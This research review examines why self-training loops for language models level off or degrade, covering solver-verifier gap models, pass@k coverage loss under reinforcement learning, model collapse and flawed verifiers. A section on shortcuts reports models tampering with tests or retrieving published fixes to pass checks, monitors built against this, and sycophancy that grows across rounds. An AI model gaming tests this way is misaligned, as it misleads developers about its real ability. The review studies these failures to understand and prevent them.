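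| | Student compared with teacher | Outputs or attempts per task, student and teacher | Did only the teacher have a verifier at test time? | Does the scaffold still help the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues, CAR-Bench hallucination | Slightly ahead | 1 and several | Yes, an evaluator | Not reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Slightly behind | 1 and up to 16 | No | Not reported |
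| Jayalath and colleagues | Ahead in most tests | 1 and 9 | No | Very little |
| Zuo and colleagues | Ahead | 1 and 64 | No | Yes |

The teacher uses more computation per answer than the student, so the imbalance doesn't weaken the case for the students that won. But if training is counted, the student may have used more. Zuo and colleagues' model made about 5,000 attempts at each AIME question during training, far more than the 64 in the vote it beat. That much computation would be easier to justify if the student went on to answer many new questions.

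Running the student in the teacher's scaffold gives both the same number of attempts. It also shows whether another round of training is likely to help, because the student in the scaffold, A[M₁], is the next teacher. Suppose a teacher scores 60. One student scores 65 alone and 66 in the scaffold, while another scores 55 alone and 70 in the scaffold. The first student beats its teacher, but the scaffold adds only one point for a second round to distil. The second scores below its teacher but has 15 points left to distil. AlphaGo Zero's network resembled the second student because it remained far weaker without search.

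For this test, the scaffold has to include any verifier that filters the training data, because keeping only the student's successes can still produce better examples after the rest of the scaffold has stopped helping.

By the end of training in Jayalath and colleagues' experiments, combining eight of a student's answers was barely better than taking one. The answers had become so similar that there was little disagreement left to resolve, and improvement stopped. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, voting still raised the trained model's score. On one set of competition problems, the single-answer score and the voting score both rose throughout training, so the labels produced by voting were improving as well. In Tian and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, the scaffold still helped the smaller trained model but not the larger one.

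The training method can affect how much the scaffold helps afterwards. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a proof-writing model with ordinary reinforcement learning and another inside a scaffold in which the model reasons for a while, summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The two versions scored about the same in a single turn, but with the scaffold, the version that had trained in it was better at every turn. The gap was largest within the first three turns, the number used in training. The final model scored 40% alone on a test of Olympiad-level proofs and 57% in a scaffold that let it use up to two million tokens per problem.

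*LoOPSD* (2026) continues distilling only while amplification still improves the model. Its teacher is the current model with some layers looped, or run more than once, which takes more computation but no new weights. After each round of distillation, the method searches for a loop that improves the new student. It stops when no loop does so in validation, or when it reaches a preset number of rounds.

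## Why repeated rounds tend to level off

Most self-training loops gain less with each round. ReST-EM's improvement on competition mathematics came mainly in its first round, and the larger of the two SWE-Gym models that learned from their own runs solved no more tasks after its second round than after its first. When a model judges its own answers, the gains probably shrink partly because its answering improves faster than its judging. A perfect checker removes that problem, but the loop can still run out of new solutions to learn from.

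### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, use two equations to describe how a model's abilities to answer and to judge change during training. In their loop, a model writes N answers to each question, scores them, discards those with low scores and trains on the remaining answer it is most certain of. They measure uncertainty as the negative log-probability that the model gives an answer. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average for answers from a single attempt, and verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the average for the selected answers. Lower values mean greater ability, and U_v normally starts below U_s.

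The gap between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives both kinds of improvement. If t counts epochs, each of which includes answering, selecting and training, then

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, k sets how strongly the gap drives them, and b allows improvement to stop before the gap has closed. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). If α is larger than β and b is zero, the solution is

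G(t) = G(0) · e^(−k(α − β)t)

so the gap shrinks by the same proportion in every epoch.

Suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0, and the uncertainties start at 1.0 and 0.7.

| Epoch | Solver uncertainty | Verifier uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.674 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.689 | 0.622 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.015 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

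The solver improves by 0.104 in the first epoch and by 0.007 in the tenth. With b = 0.06, improvement would stop when the gap reached 0.06, leaving the solver at 0.68 and the verifier at 0.62.

Levelling off depends on α being larger than β, which Sun and colleagues assume. If the two were equal, the gap would stay at 0.3 and the solver would gain the same amount every epoch. The gap would widen only if the verifier improved faster than the solver. With the two values swapped, it would grow to 0.40 after one epoch and 0.55 after two, and the solver would gain more each epoch until the verifier's uncertainty reached zero during the fourth. So the gains can compound only if training on selected answers improves the model's ability to select answers more than its ability to produce them, which seems unlikely when the training data contains answers and no judgments.

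Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of self-training on mathematics problems. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, but these scores are for the training questions.

The good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because an exponential curve with an adjustable start, limit and rate can match most series that flatten smoothly. The equations also imply that, for a given verifier, a solver that starts out worse ends up better. In the example, starting at 1.1 instead of 1.0 lowers the limit from 0.60 to 0.57. Few people would expect that of a real model, so the equations are more useful for describing how gains shrink than for forecasting where they end.

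A comparison of one-billion-parameter models at different stages of training is consistent with this. The fitted α was 146.3 for a model that had received only standard fine-tuning after pre-training and 16.0 for one that had also received extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning, so the second model had less left to gain from its own judgment.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. This raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where both models already came close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%, it raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.8. Introducing the outside answers early or late made little difference.

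### The gap measured in accuracy

Uncertainty is an indirect measure of ability, since a model can be certain and wrong. Song and colleagues had already measured a similar gap in accuracy, the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers. If a model gets 530 of 1,000 answers right and approves 800 of them, of which 460 are right, the gap is 57.5% − 53.0%, or 4.5 points. A student that copied the approved answers perfectly would gain 4.5 points.

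Song and colleagues tracked this gap over repeated rounds in four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, all now several generations old. On GSM8K it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and on MATH within about four. It shrank as quickly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The gaps also started small, at 4.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the largest. The two smaller models improved by more than this in the first round, but the excess came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

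Some tasks have no gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. On factual questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own judgment added at most 0.3 points, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. A finished sudoku grid is easy to check in principle, but checking it can still be too hard for a particular model. On small puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did nothing for the three smaller Qwen-2 models.

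### Sharpening towards a fixed target

In Huang and colleagues' theory, self-training levels off because it has a fixed target, the response to which the base model gives the highest probability. They call a model sharpened once it gives nearly all its probability to that response on nearly every prompt. After that, drawing many samples and keeping the most likely one adds almost nothing, because the model would almost always have written that response anyway.

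One training objective rewards a model for likely responses and penalises it for moving away from the base model. When the two terms have equal weight, the ideal result is to square each response's probability and rescale the squares to total 1. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first answer's share rises to 69% after one round. If each new model serves as the base for the next, the share rises to 84% after the second round and 96% after the third. The first answer always stays ahead, so if the second is correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 4% while the model becomes steadily more certain.

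Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs to reach the target grows at least in proportion to C. Here C is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the base model's probability of its most likely response. If every token of that response has probability 0.8, a 20-token response has probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and C is about 87. For 200 tokens, C is about 2 × 10¹⁹. Accepting responses that are nearly as likely greatly reduces the number of samples required. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can also avoid depending on C, if the set of possible models has enough structure that one response gives information about others.

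### Strozzi's test with an exact checker

A program that checks answers without error gives a loop a better target than the model's own preferences. Strozzi's text-editing experiment uses such a checker. He ran the model, Qwen3-4B, on a single graphics card with its weights compressed to four bits each. In each task, the model sees two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as "Zoe Lee" becoming "L" and "Al Roy" becoming "R", and writes a short program that makes the same change. The checker then runs the program on examples the model has not seen, which can expose a program that fits only the first two. For example, a program that picks the second capital letter works for both names but returns "A" instead of "L" for "Mary Ann Lee".

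Strozzi's base model is a version of the model that he fine-tuned to write such programs before the loop began. In each of two rounds, he had the current model attempt new tasks, then trained the next model only on the programs the checker accepted. No larger model took part. The easy test tasks, like the training tasks, combined up to three operations, and the hard ones combined up to four.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
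|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@8, round 1 (mean of four training runs) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Gain in pass@8, round 2 (mean of four training runs) | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| pass@8, base model and trained model (one run) | 46.0% and 53.0% | 38.0% and 46.0% |
| pass@64, base model and trained model (one run) | 68.0% and 61.5% | 57.5% and 52.5% |

As a share of the points still missing, the average gain fell from about 13% to 4% on easy tasks and from about 8% to 5% on hard tasks, so the test's ceiling does not explain the slowdown. Strozzi attributes the slowdown to the loop using up what the base model could already reach.

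With 64 attempts, the base model overtook the trained one on both sets of tasks in all four runs. On easy tasks, going from 8 attempts to 64 added 22 points for the base model but only 8.5 for the trained model. Extra sampling, the simplest way to find new training examples, would therefore find fewer of them after two rounds than before the first.

The scaffold also became less useful. Strozzi trained a second copy of the model, a critic, to choose among programs that fit the two visible examples. At the start, using the critic raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 points over taking any program that fit. As training continued, the candidate programs gave different outputs on unseen examples less often, so the critic's choice made a difference less often.

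Strozzi's result conflicts with part of what Song and colleagues found. In their loops, pass@k at large k also fell over the rounds when a model checked the answers, even a stronger model. It did not fall when they filtered with the correct answers, so they concluded that the loss came from training on wrong answers the verifier had approved. Strozzi's checker approved no program that failed on the unseen examples, yet coverage still fell. The results may differ because GSM8K was easy enough that most problems stayed solvable given many attempts, which left little coverage to lose. They may also differ because each of Strozzi's models trained on only one round's data.

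The experiment used only one four-billion-parameter model, two rounds and four training runs, all on one artificial kind of task. Strozzi considers four runs too few for a reliable confidence interval, and he measured pass@64 with only one choice of visible examples. He also warns that the checker may have contributed to the outcome, because it rewards only correct programs that the model already writes, and nothing in the loop encourages the model to try unfamiliar ones.

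### The same crossover in reinforcement learning

In 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found the same crossover in models trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on problems held out from training during GRPO training on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
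| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score leveled off after the first 150 steps, while coverage fell faster and faster. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 26.1% at step 150 to 42.5% at step 450.

On one competition exam with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 with enough attempts and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions to two of these problems. From this and similar evidence on code and visual problems, the study concluded that the training had made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. A much stronger teacher can supply solutions that a model training on its own outputs lacks, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model by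 a wide margin at every number of attempts.

On MATH-500, however, coverage rose at first. The trained model's pass@256 was 97.2% after 150 steps, a percentage point above the base model's, and fell below the base model's only with further training.

### How training loses rare solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why training often fails to help with problems that a model solves once in a hundred attempts, even though every success gets a reward. A typical training step draws eight answers per problem. At a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong 92.3% of the time, and GRPO then gets no signal from that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that all problems share. Before training ever rewards the rare solution, these changes may make it too unlikely to appear.

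Zhou's remedy trains as usual on problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the others, it adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Over three training runs, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula for pass@k. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is one in eight. So once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, more training on it can hardly improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

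In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3% over 20 epochs. On two hard benchmarks, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even while the total number it can solve falls. During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because their method penalises wrong answers, the model can learn even from a group of attempts with no right ones.

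The two remedies are nearly opposites, since Zhou protects unsolved problems from training and Chen and colleagues train only on those problems. But both reduce the loss of coverage, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the training recipe and is not an unavoidable result of a model learning from its own answers.

### What pass@k can prove

If a base model overtakes its trained successor at 256 attempts per problem, the successor has lost more problems than it has gained at that number of attempts. It may still have gained some. The crossover also doesn't establish a limit on ability, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution with enough attempts.

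A model that fails every attempt at a problem may also still be able to solve it. A model with a 1.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 5% of the time. With a 0.2% chance, it does so 60% of the time. If researchers tested the model with the 0.2% chance twice, making 256 attempts each time and doing no training in between, the problem would look newly solvable in about a quarter of cases (0.6 × 0.4). Some problems that appear to become solvable or unsolvable after training will therefore have done so by chance. Strozzi found a related effect: his base model scored zero on a few examples of some types of task, but solved some when he tested more examples. Comparing two separate sets of samples from the base model would show how many of these changes to expect by chance.

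Lucky guesses distort the measure in the other direction. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random gives about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. Counting this way changes the ranking of popular training methods.

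Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead count an attempt as a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also explain how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30%, and the model produces both equally often, the average reward is 0.6. Sound reasoning then receives 0.3 more than average and flawed reasoning 0.3 less, so training favours sound reasoning.

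The strength of this reply depends on how much of the base model's success at large k is luck. The 2025 study included hand checks of solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The base model also overtook the trained one on programming problems, where guesswork almost never passes every test. But the hand checks covered few problems, while Wen and colleagues could examine far more solutions by using an eight-billion-parameter model as the judge. That judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it may be biased towards the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

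Longer training may change the outcome. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates on solutions the model already tends to produce and can narrow its range, while prolonged training explores others and can widen it. In the runs described above, coverage instead fell further as training went on. But ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning run on more varied tasks, raised pass@k at every k tested and solved problems that its base model had failed at all of those values.

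## How repeated rounds can make a model worse

Some loops make the model worse instead of levelling off. A second round of ReST-EM lowered the model's test score on programming problems, and Pan and colleagues' coding agent solved fewer tasks after they added its own successful runs to its training data. Further rounds can narrow the range of a model's outputs, teach it wrong answers that the verifier accepted, turn a way of cheating the verifier into a habit, or strengthen traits that nobody selected for.

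### Loss of variety

When each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's outputs, rare outputs disappear first, and eventually the model produces almost nothing but the most typical ones. Shumailov et al. (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. Suppose a model writes an unusual kind of proof once in 1,000 attempts, and its successor trains on 1,000 of its outputs. The chance that none of them contains such a proof is 37%. If none does, a successor that copies its data perfectly would never write one, and neither would any later generation. If this continues long enough, only one kind of output remains, and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original outputs. Real networks add further errors because they cannot represent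 or learn the data exactly.

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on generated text with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text as the original data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations of the model that trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance worsened only slightly.

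Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage comes from throwing old data away. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Prediction error rose when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

The mathematical argument uses simple linear models. If the first model's error is 1, the error after ten generations is 10 when new data replace the old. It is about 2.9 when each dataset is entirely new but as large as the accumulated one would have been, so a larger dataset alone does not stop the error from growing. When new data are added to the old, the error is at most about 1.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

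*Position* (2025), a review of the debate, counts eight definitions of model collapse and calls it unrealistic to assume that developers delete all earlier data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when developers keep that data, the final model can be worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. These findings don't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since a model's error can stay within a limit without falling.

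Most of this work concerns unfiltered text, whereas a self-training loop has a verifier. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that a verified subset of synthetic data can substantially outperform unverified synthetic data, and sometimes a full human-written dataset. But filtering for correctness does not preserve variety. Strozzi's student solved fewer tasks within 64 attempts than its base model did, even though the checker was exact.

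A model can also lose variety without training on its own outputs. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on an existing set of mathematics solutions. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved within 32 attempts peaked early and then fell. Across 100 attempts at the same problem, the models increasingly repeated both their steps and their answers.

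Reinforcement learning can narrow outputs further. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with several equally good strategies. Whichever strategy happens to earn rewards first becomes more likely, so it earns more rewards, until the model uses only that one. A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the original mix of good strategies but cannot restore variety the model has already lost.

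To fix this, Dang and colleagues averaged each weight in the final model with the same weight from an early stage of fine-tuning. This almost completely restored pass@k and also improved pass@1. When a scaffold chose among many answers to MATH-500 problems, the averaged model did 5 to 7% better than the final one. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data. They averaged models within a single run of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that averaging would preserve variety over many rounds of self-training.

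### Wrong answers that pass the check

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows what it accepts from 1,000 attempts at tasks of different difficulty.

| Model's success rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
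| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |

The data are therefore worst on the hard tasks, where the model has the most to learn. Correcting the bias towards easy tasks can increase the share of wrong answers in the training data. If a developer pools all the accepted answers from the first and last rows, 94% are right, but only 64% are right if the developer takes equal numbers from each row.

The effect of repeated rounds depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random. If it accepts a random 5% of wrong answers each round, and each student copies the accepted answers perfectly, success on the hardest task rises from 2% to 29%, then 89%, then 99%. If it always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, perhaps because they share a bug that no test covers, success rises to 29% and stays there, while the other 71% of the student's answers contain the bug. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes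 this as a selection process that removes the errors a verifier can detect and keeps the rest.

Real test suites have such gaps. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. A model could not fix these faults by revising its program, because no visible test failed.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much false acceptance harms training. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied only the share of correct programs. The gains below are in single-attempt accuracy on new problems, averaged over 23 training runs.

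| Share of training programs that were correct | Gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

Halving the share of correct programs halved the gain. In a related test, training only on wrong programs left single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 3.2 points. In these experiments, accepting wrong programs mostly wasted a round of training, and it reduced variety before it reduced accuracy.

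Rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When Zhou and colleagues withheld three quarters of the correct programs, accuracy barely changed, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Letting in 25% wrong programs lowered it by 1.6 points. Training on programs that passed every hidden test raised accuracy from 20.4% to 25.5%, while training on programs that passed at least half the tests but not all of them raised it by only 2.1 points. Strictness is therefore the safer choice when filtering training data, but under GRPO, rejecting correct answers does harm because the model learns to avoid them.

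When there are no tests, a developer can ask a model to judge each answer several times and keep only those whose approvals reach a threshold. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the judgments became more accurate as this threshold rose. For the 2% task above, requiring two approvals would raise the share of right answers from 29% to 89% if the verifier's errors were independent, but it would not help if the verifier made the same mistakes both times.

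In some loops, the model also writes its own tasks, which need checking too. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. A filter ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or printed different results. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested. Rewarding the model for matching the program's actual output did not help, because the model filled its training set with programs whose output was ambiguous.

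When a filter let through 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the model's reward for agreement and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the test tasks did not collapse until the filter let through 40%. Comparing rewards with true accuracy on a sample of training tasks would have given a developer an early warning.

### Shortcuts that become habits

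A flaw in the verifier does more harm when the model can exploit it more easily than it can solve the task. Suppose an agent works honestly in 99% of its runs and succeeds in a tenth of them, while in the other 1% it tampers with the tests and always passes. Tampered runs then make up 9% of the accepted runs. If training on the accepted runs teaches the model to use each approach as often as it appears there, but doesn't improve its honest work, tampered runs make up 50% of the accepted runs in the second round and 91% in the third.

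Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) documented a real case in *Countdown-Code*, where they asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program that came with a test. The model occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, for instance by changing the test. The team kept the 15,599 runs that passed, as many developers would, and the model had cheated in about 1.2% of them.

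Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning on these puzzles learned to cheat. The team then trained the other six on the o4-mini runs before reinforcement learning. Their cheating rates were still near zero after this imitation stage, but several began to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. It almost always tampered with the test, as in the examples it had seen. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated. The teacher here was another company's model, but if a model were trained on its own runs, its shortcuts would pass the same filter.

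The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. On these, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions passing the visible tests that did so by exploiting them rose from 3% to 38%.

Removing the cheating runs before imitation worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model genuinely solved about 78% of puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Penalizing tampering also reduced cheating, and the model still improved at the puzzles. Telling the model not to tamper suppressed cheating but made it worse at solving puzzles, and with the strictest wording it genuinely solved none.

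*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes the same problem in a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning. The agent sometimes looked up the published fix instead of working it out. Only 4.3% of runs retrieved a solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all runs, so training rewarded the habit. As training continued, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of tasks solved without shortcuts fell sharply.

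The team added a monitor that checked the whole run and penalised suspicious steps. They regularly reviewed new runs and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

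A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the worse model. But the same monitor trained and scored the agent, so the 60.5% may include shortcuts that the monitor missed.

Models may need better monitoring as they improve. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more often. A training loop that improves a model's skills may therefore also make it better at finding flaws in a fixed verifier.

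### Traits nobody selected for

Training on a model's own outputs might also strengthen traits that no verifier checks, such as sycophancy. Roe and colleagues rarely saw this when each new model simply imitated the last, and some of those cases were probably due to chance. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it but faded with 26. When the team repeated the later rounds with new random choices, superstitious optimism grew in none of ten attempts and sycophancy grew in five of ten. When they retrained the first model as well, neither trait grew.

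In the imitation runs, growth usually came with a visible loss of quality. The most superstitious model eventually answered mostly in strings of lucky emojis, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

The reliable growth came from direct preference optimization, which trained each model to prefer its predecessor's responses to the original model's. This method keeps pushing the model away from the original in the same direction, whereas imitation tends to lose a little of its target each time. This kind of drift would be harder to spot because the responses mostly remained coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

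Restarting each round from the original weights removed nearly all of this growth. Traits still grew in one setting, which used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, but stopped growing after the second round. The evidence comes from small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Roe and colleagues also warn that users may consistently prefer agreeable answers, in which case repeated updates on their feedback would select for sycophancy.

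A restart resets only the model's weights. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the cheating came from the training data, so a fresh model trained on the same runs could learn it again. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines both safeguards. Each round restarts from the same base model and trains it on all the data verified so far. Any mistake that gets past the verifier then stays in the training set for every later round, unless someone removes it.

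## What has kept some loops improving

A loop that keeps the same tasks, search and verifier tends to run out of new solutions to learn from. The loops that have kept improving for longer change at least one of these between rounds. AlphaGo Zero did this automatically, because each stronger network was also a stronger opponent. Language model loops have used harder tasks, wider exploration or a better scaffold.

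### Slightly harder tasks each round

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) trains a 14-million-parameter transformer on problems whose difficulty is easy to measure, such as adding numbers of a given length. The model first learns from correct answers to short problems. In each later round it answers 50,000 slightly longer problems, then trains on its own answers together with all the earlier data. A model that has mastered 16-digit sums can often do 17-digit ones, and after training on those it can attempt 18 digits. The harder training data comes from the model's ability to solve problems slightly longer than those it was trained on, rather than from a scaffold.

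The loop has no answer key, so errors can build up. On ordinary addition, the unfiltered loop began to get worse after a few rounds and then collapsed.

Lee and colleagues prevented this with two filters. Wrong answers were often too short, so the first filter removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. For the second, they trained several models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if most or all of the models agreed on it. These models do not share weights, so they are less likely than the copies in Christiano's scheme to make the same mistake. On multiplication of five-digit by six-digit numbers, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers that at least four of five models agreed on were right 93.3% of the time.

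| Task | Hardest problems with answers supplied | Hardest problems solved later | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with the digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | Over 120 digits | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and agreement |
| Finding a route through a maze | 9 steps | 30 steps | Agreement |

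In the addition tasks, the gains stayed at one digit per round because the schedule added one digit each time, but on some tasks they grew. Multiplication reached 9 × 9 digits in 31 rounds on the standard schedule and 10 × 10 in 19 rounds on a faster one.

These results probably meet the definition of compounding, since sampling the base model many times would rarely solve the longest problems. Even a model that got each digit right 90% of the time would produce a correct 100-digit answer only about once in 38,000 attempts. But each task repeats one procedure at greater length, and the researchers knew in advance how to make the problems slightly harder, whereas nobody has a comparable scale of difficulty for software bugs or business plans.

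Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier loop by Zhang and Parkes that is closer to amplification and distillation. In each round, the model solved longer sums step by step and then learned to give the answers directly. It progressed from six digits to 24.

In formal mathematics, a loop can use new problems without an answer key, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them. Such variations can help a model work up to a problem it cannot yet solve.

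### Longer and wider exploration

The best-known claim that such training can teach a model to solve problems its base model never solved comes from ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run by NVIDIA. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the evidence that the trained model went beyond its base model comes specifically from puzzles about letters drawn on a grid, which the base model did badly on.

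The main objection is that the base model may not have had enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems on which a model's most probable answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. A test with only one attempt per problem would have made all 29 look like new abilities.

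In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test. They collected high-school competition problems that a base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts, then gave models trained from that base model 1,024 attempts at each. Of the 115 problems that ProRL's base model had failed, the first released ProRL model solved 9 and a later version with more training solved 11. A larger model from another project, trained with settings that encourage varied answers, solved 21 of the 99 problems its own base model had failed.

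Some of these successes may be luck. The base model scores zero because the problems were chosen from its failures. If it had a one-in-12,500 chance of solving each problem on each attempt, a fresh set of 1,024 attempts per problem would also solve about nine of the 115. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found much larger gains in two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger teacher model's reasoning. Those models solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed. The base models could therefore learn to solve such problems, but reinforcement learning seldom found the solutions by itself.

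The best evidence of a new ability comes from a different experiment, on a family of programming puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles within 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. If the base model failed 128 times on each puzzle, it failed 12,800 times in total, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Too few attempts by the base model can't plausibly explain the rise to 100%.

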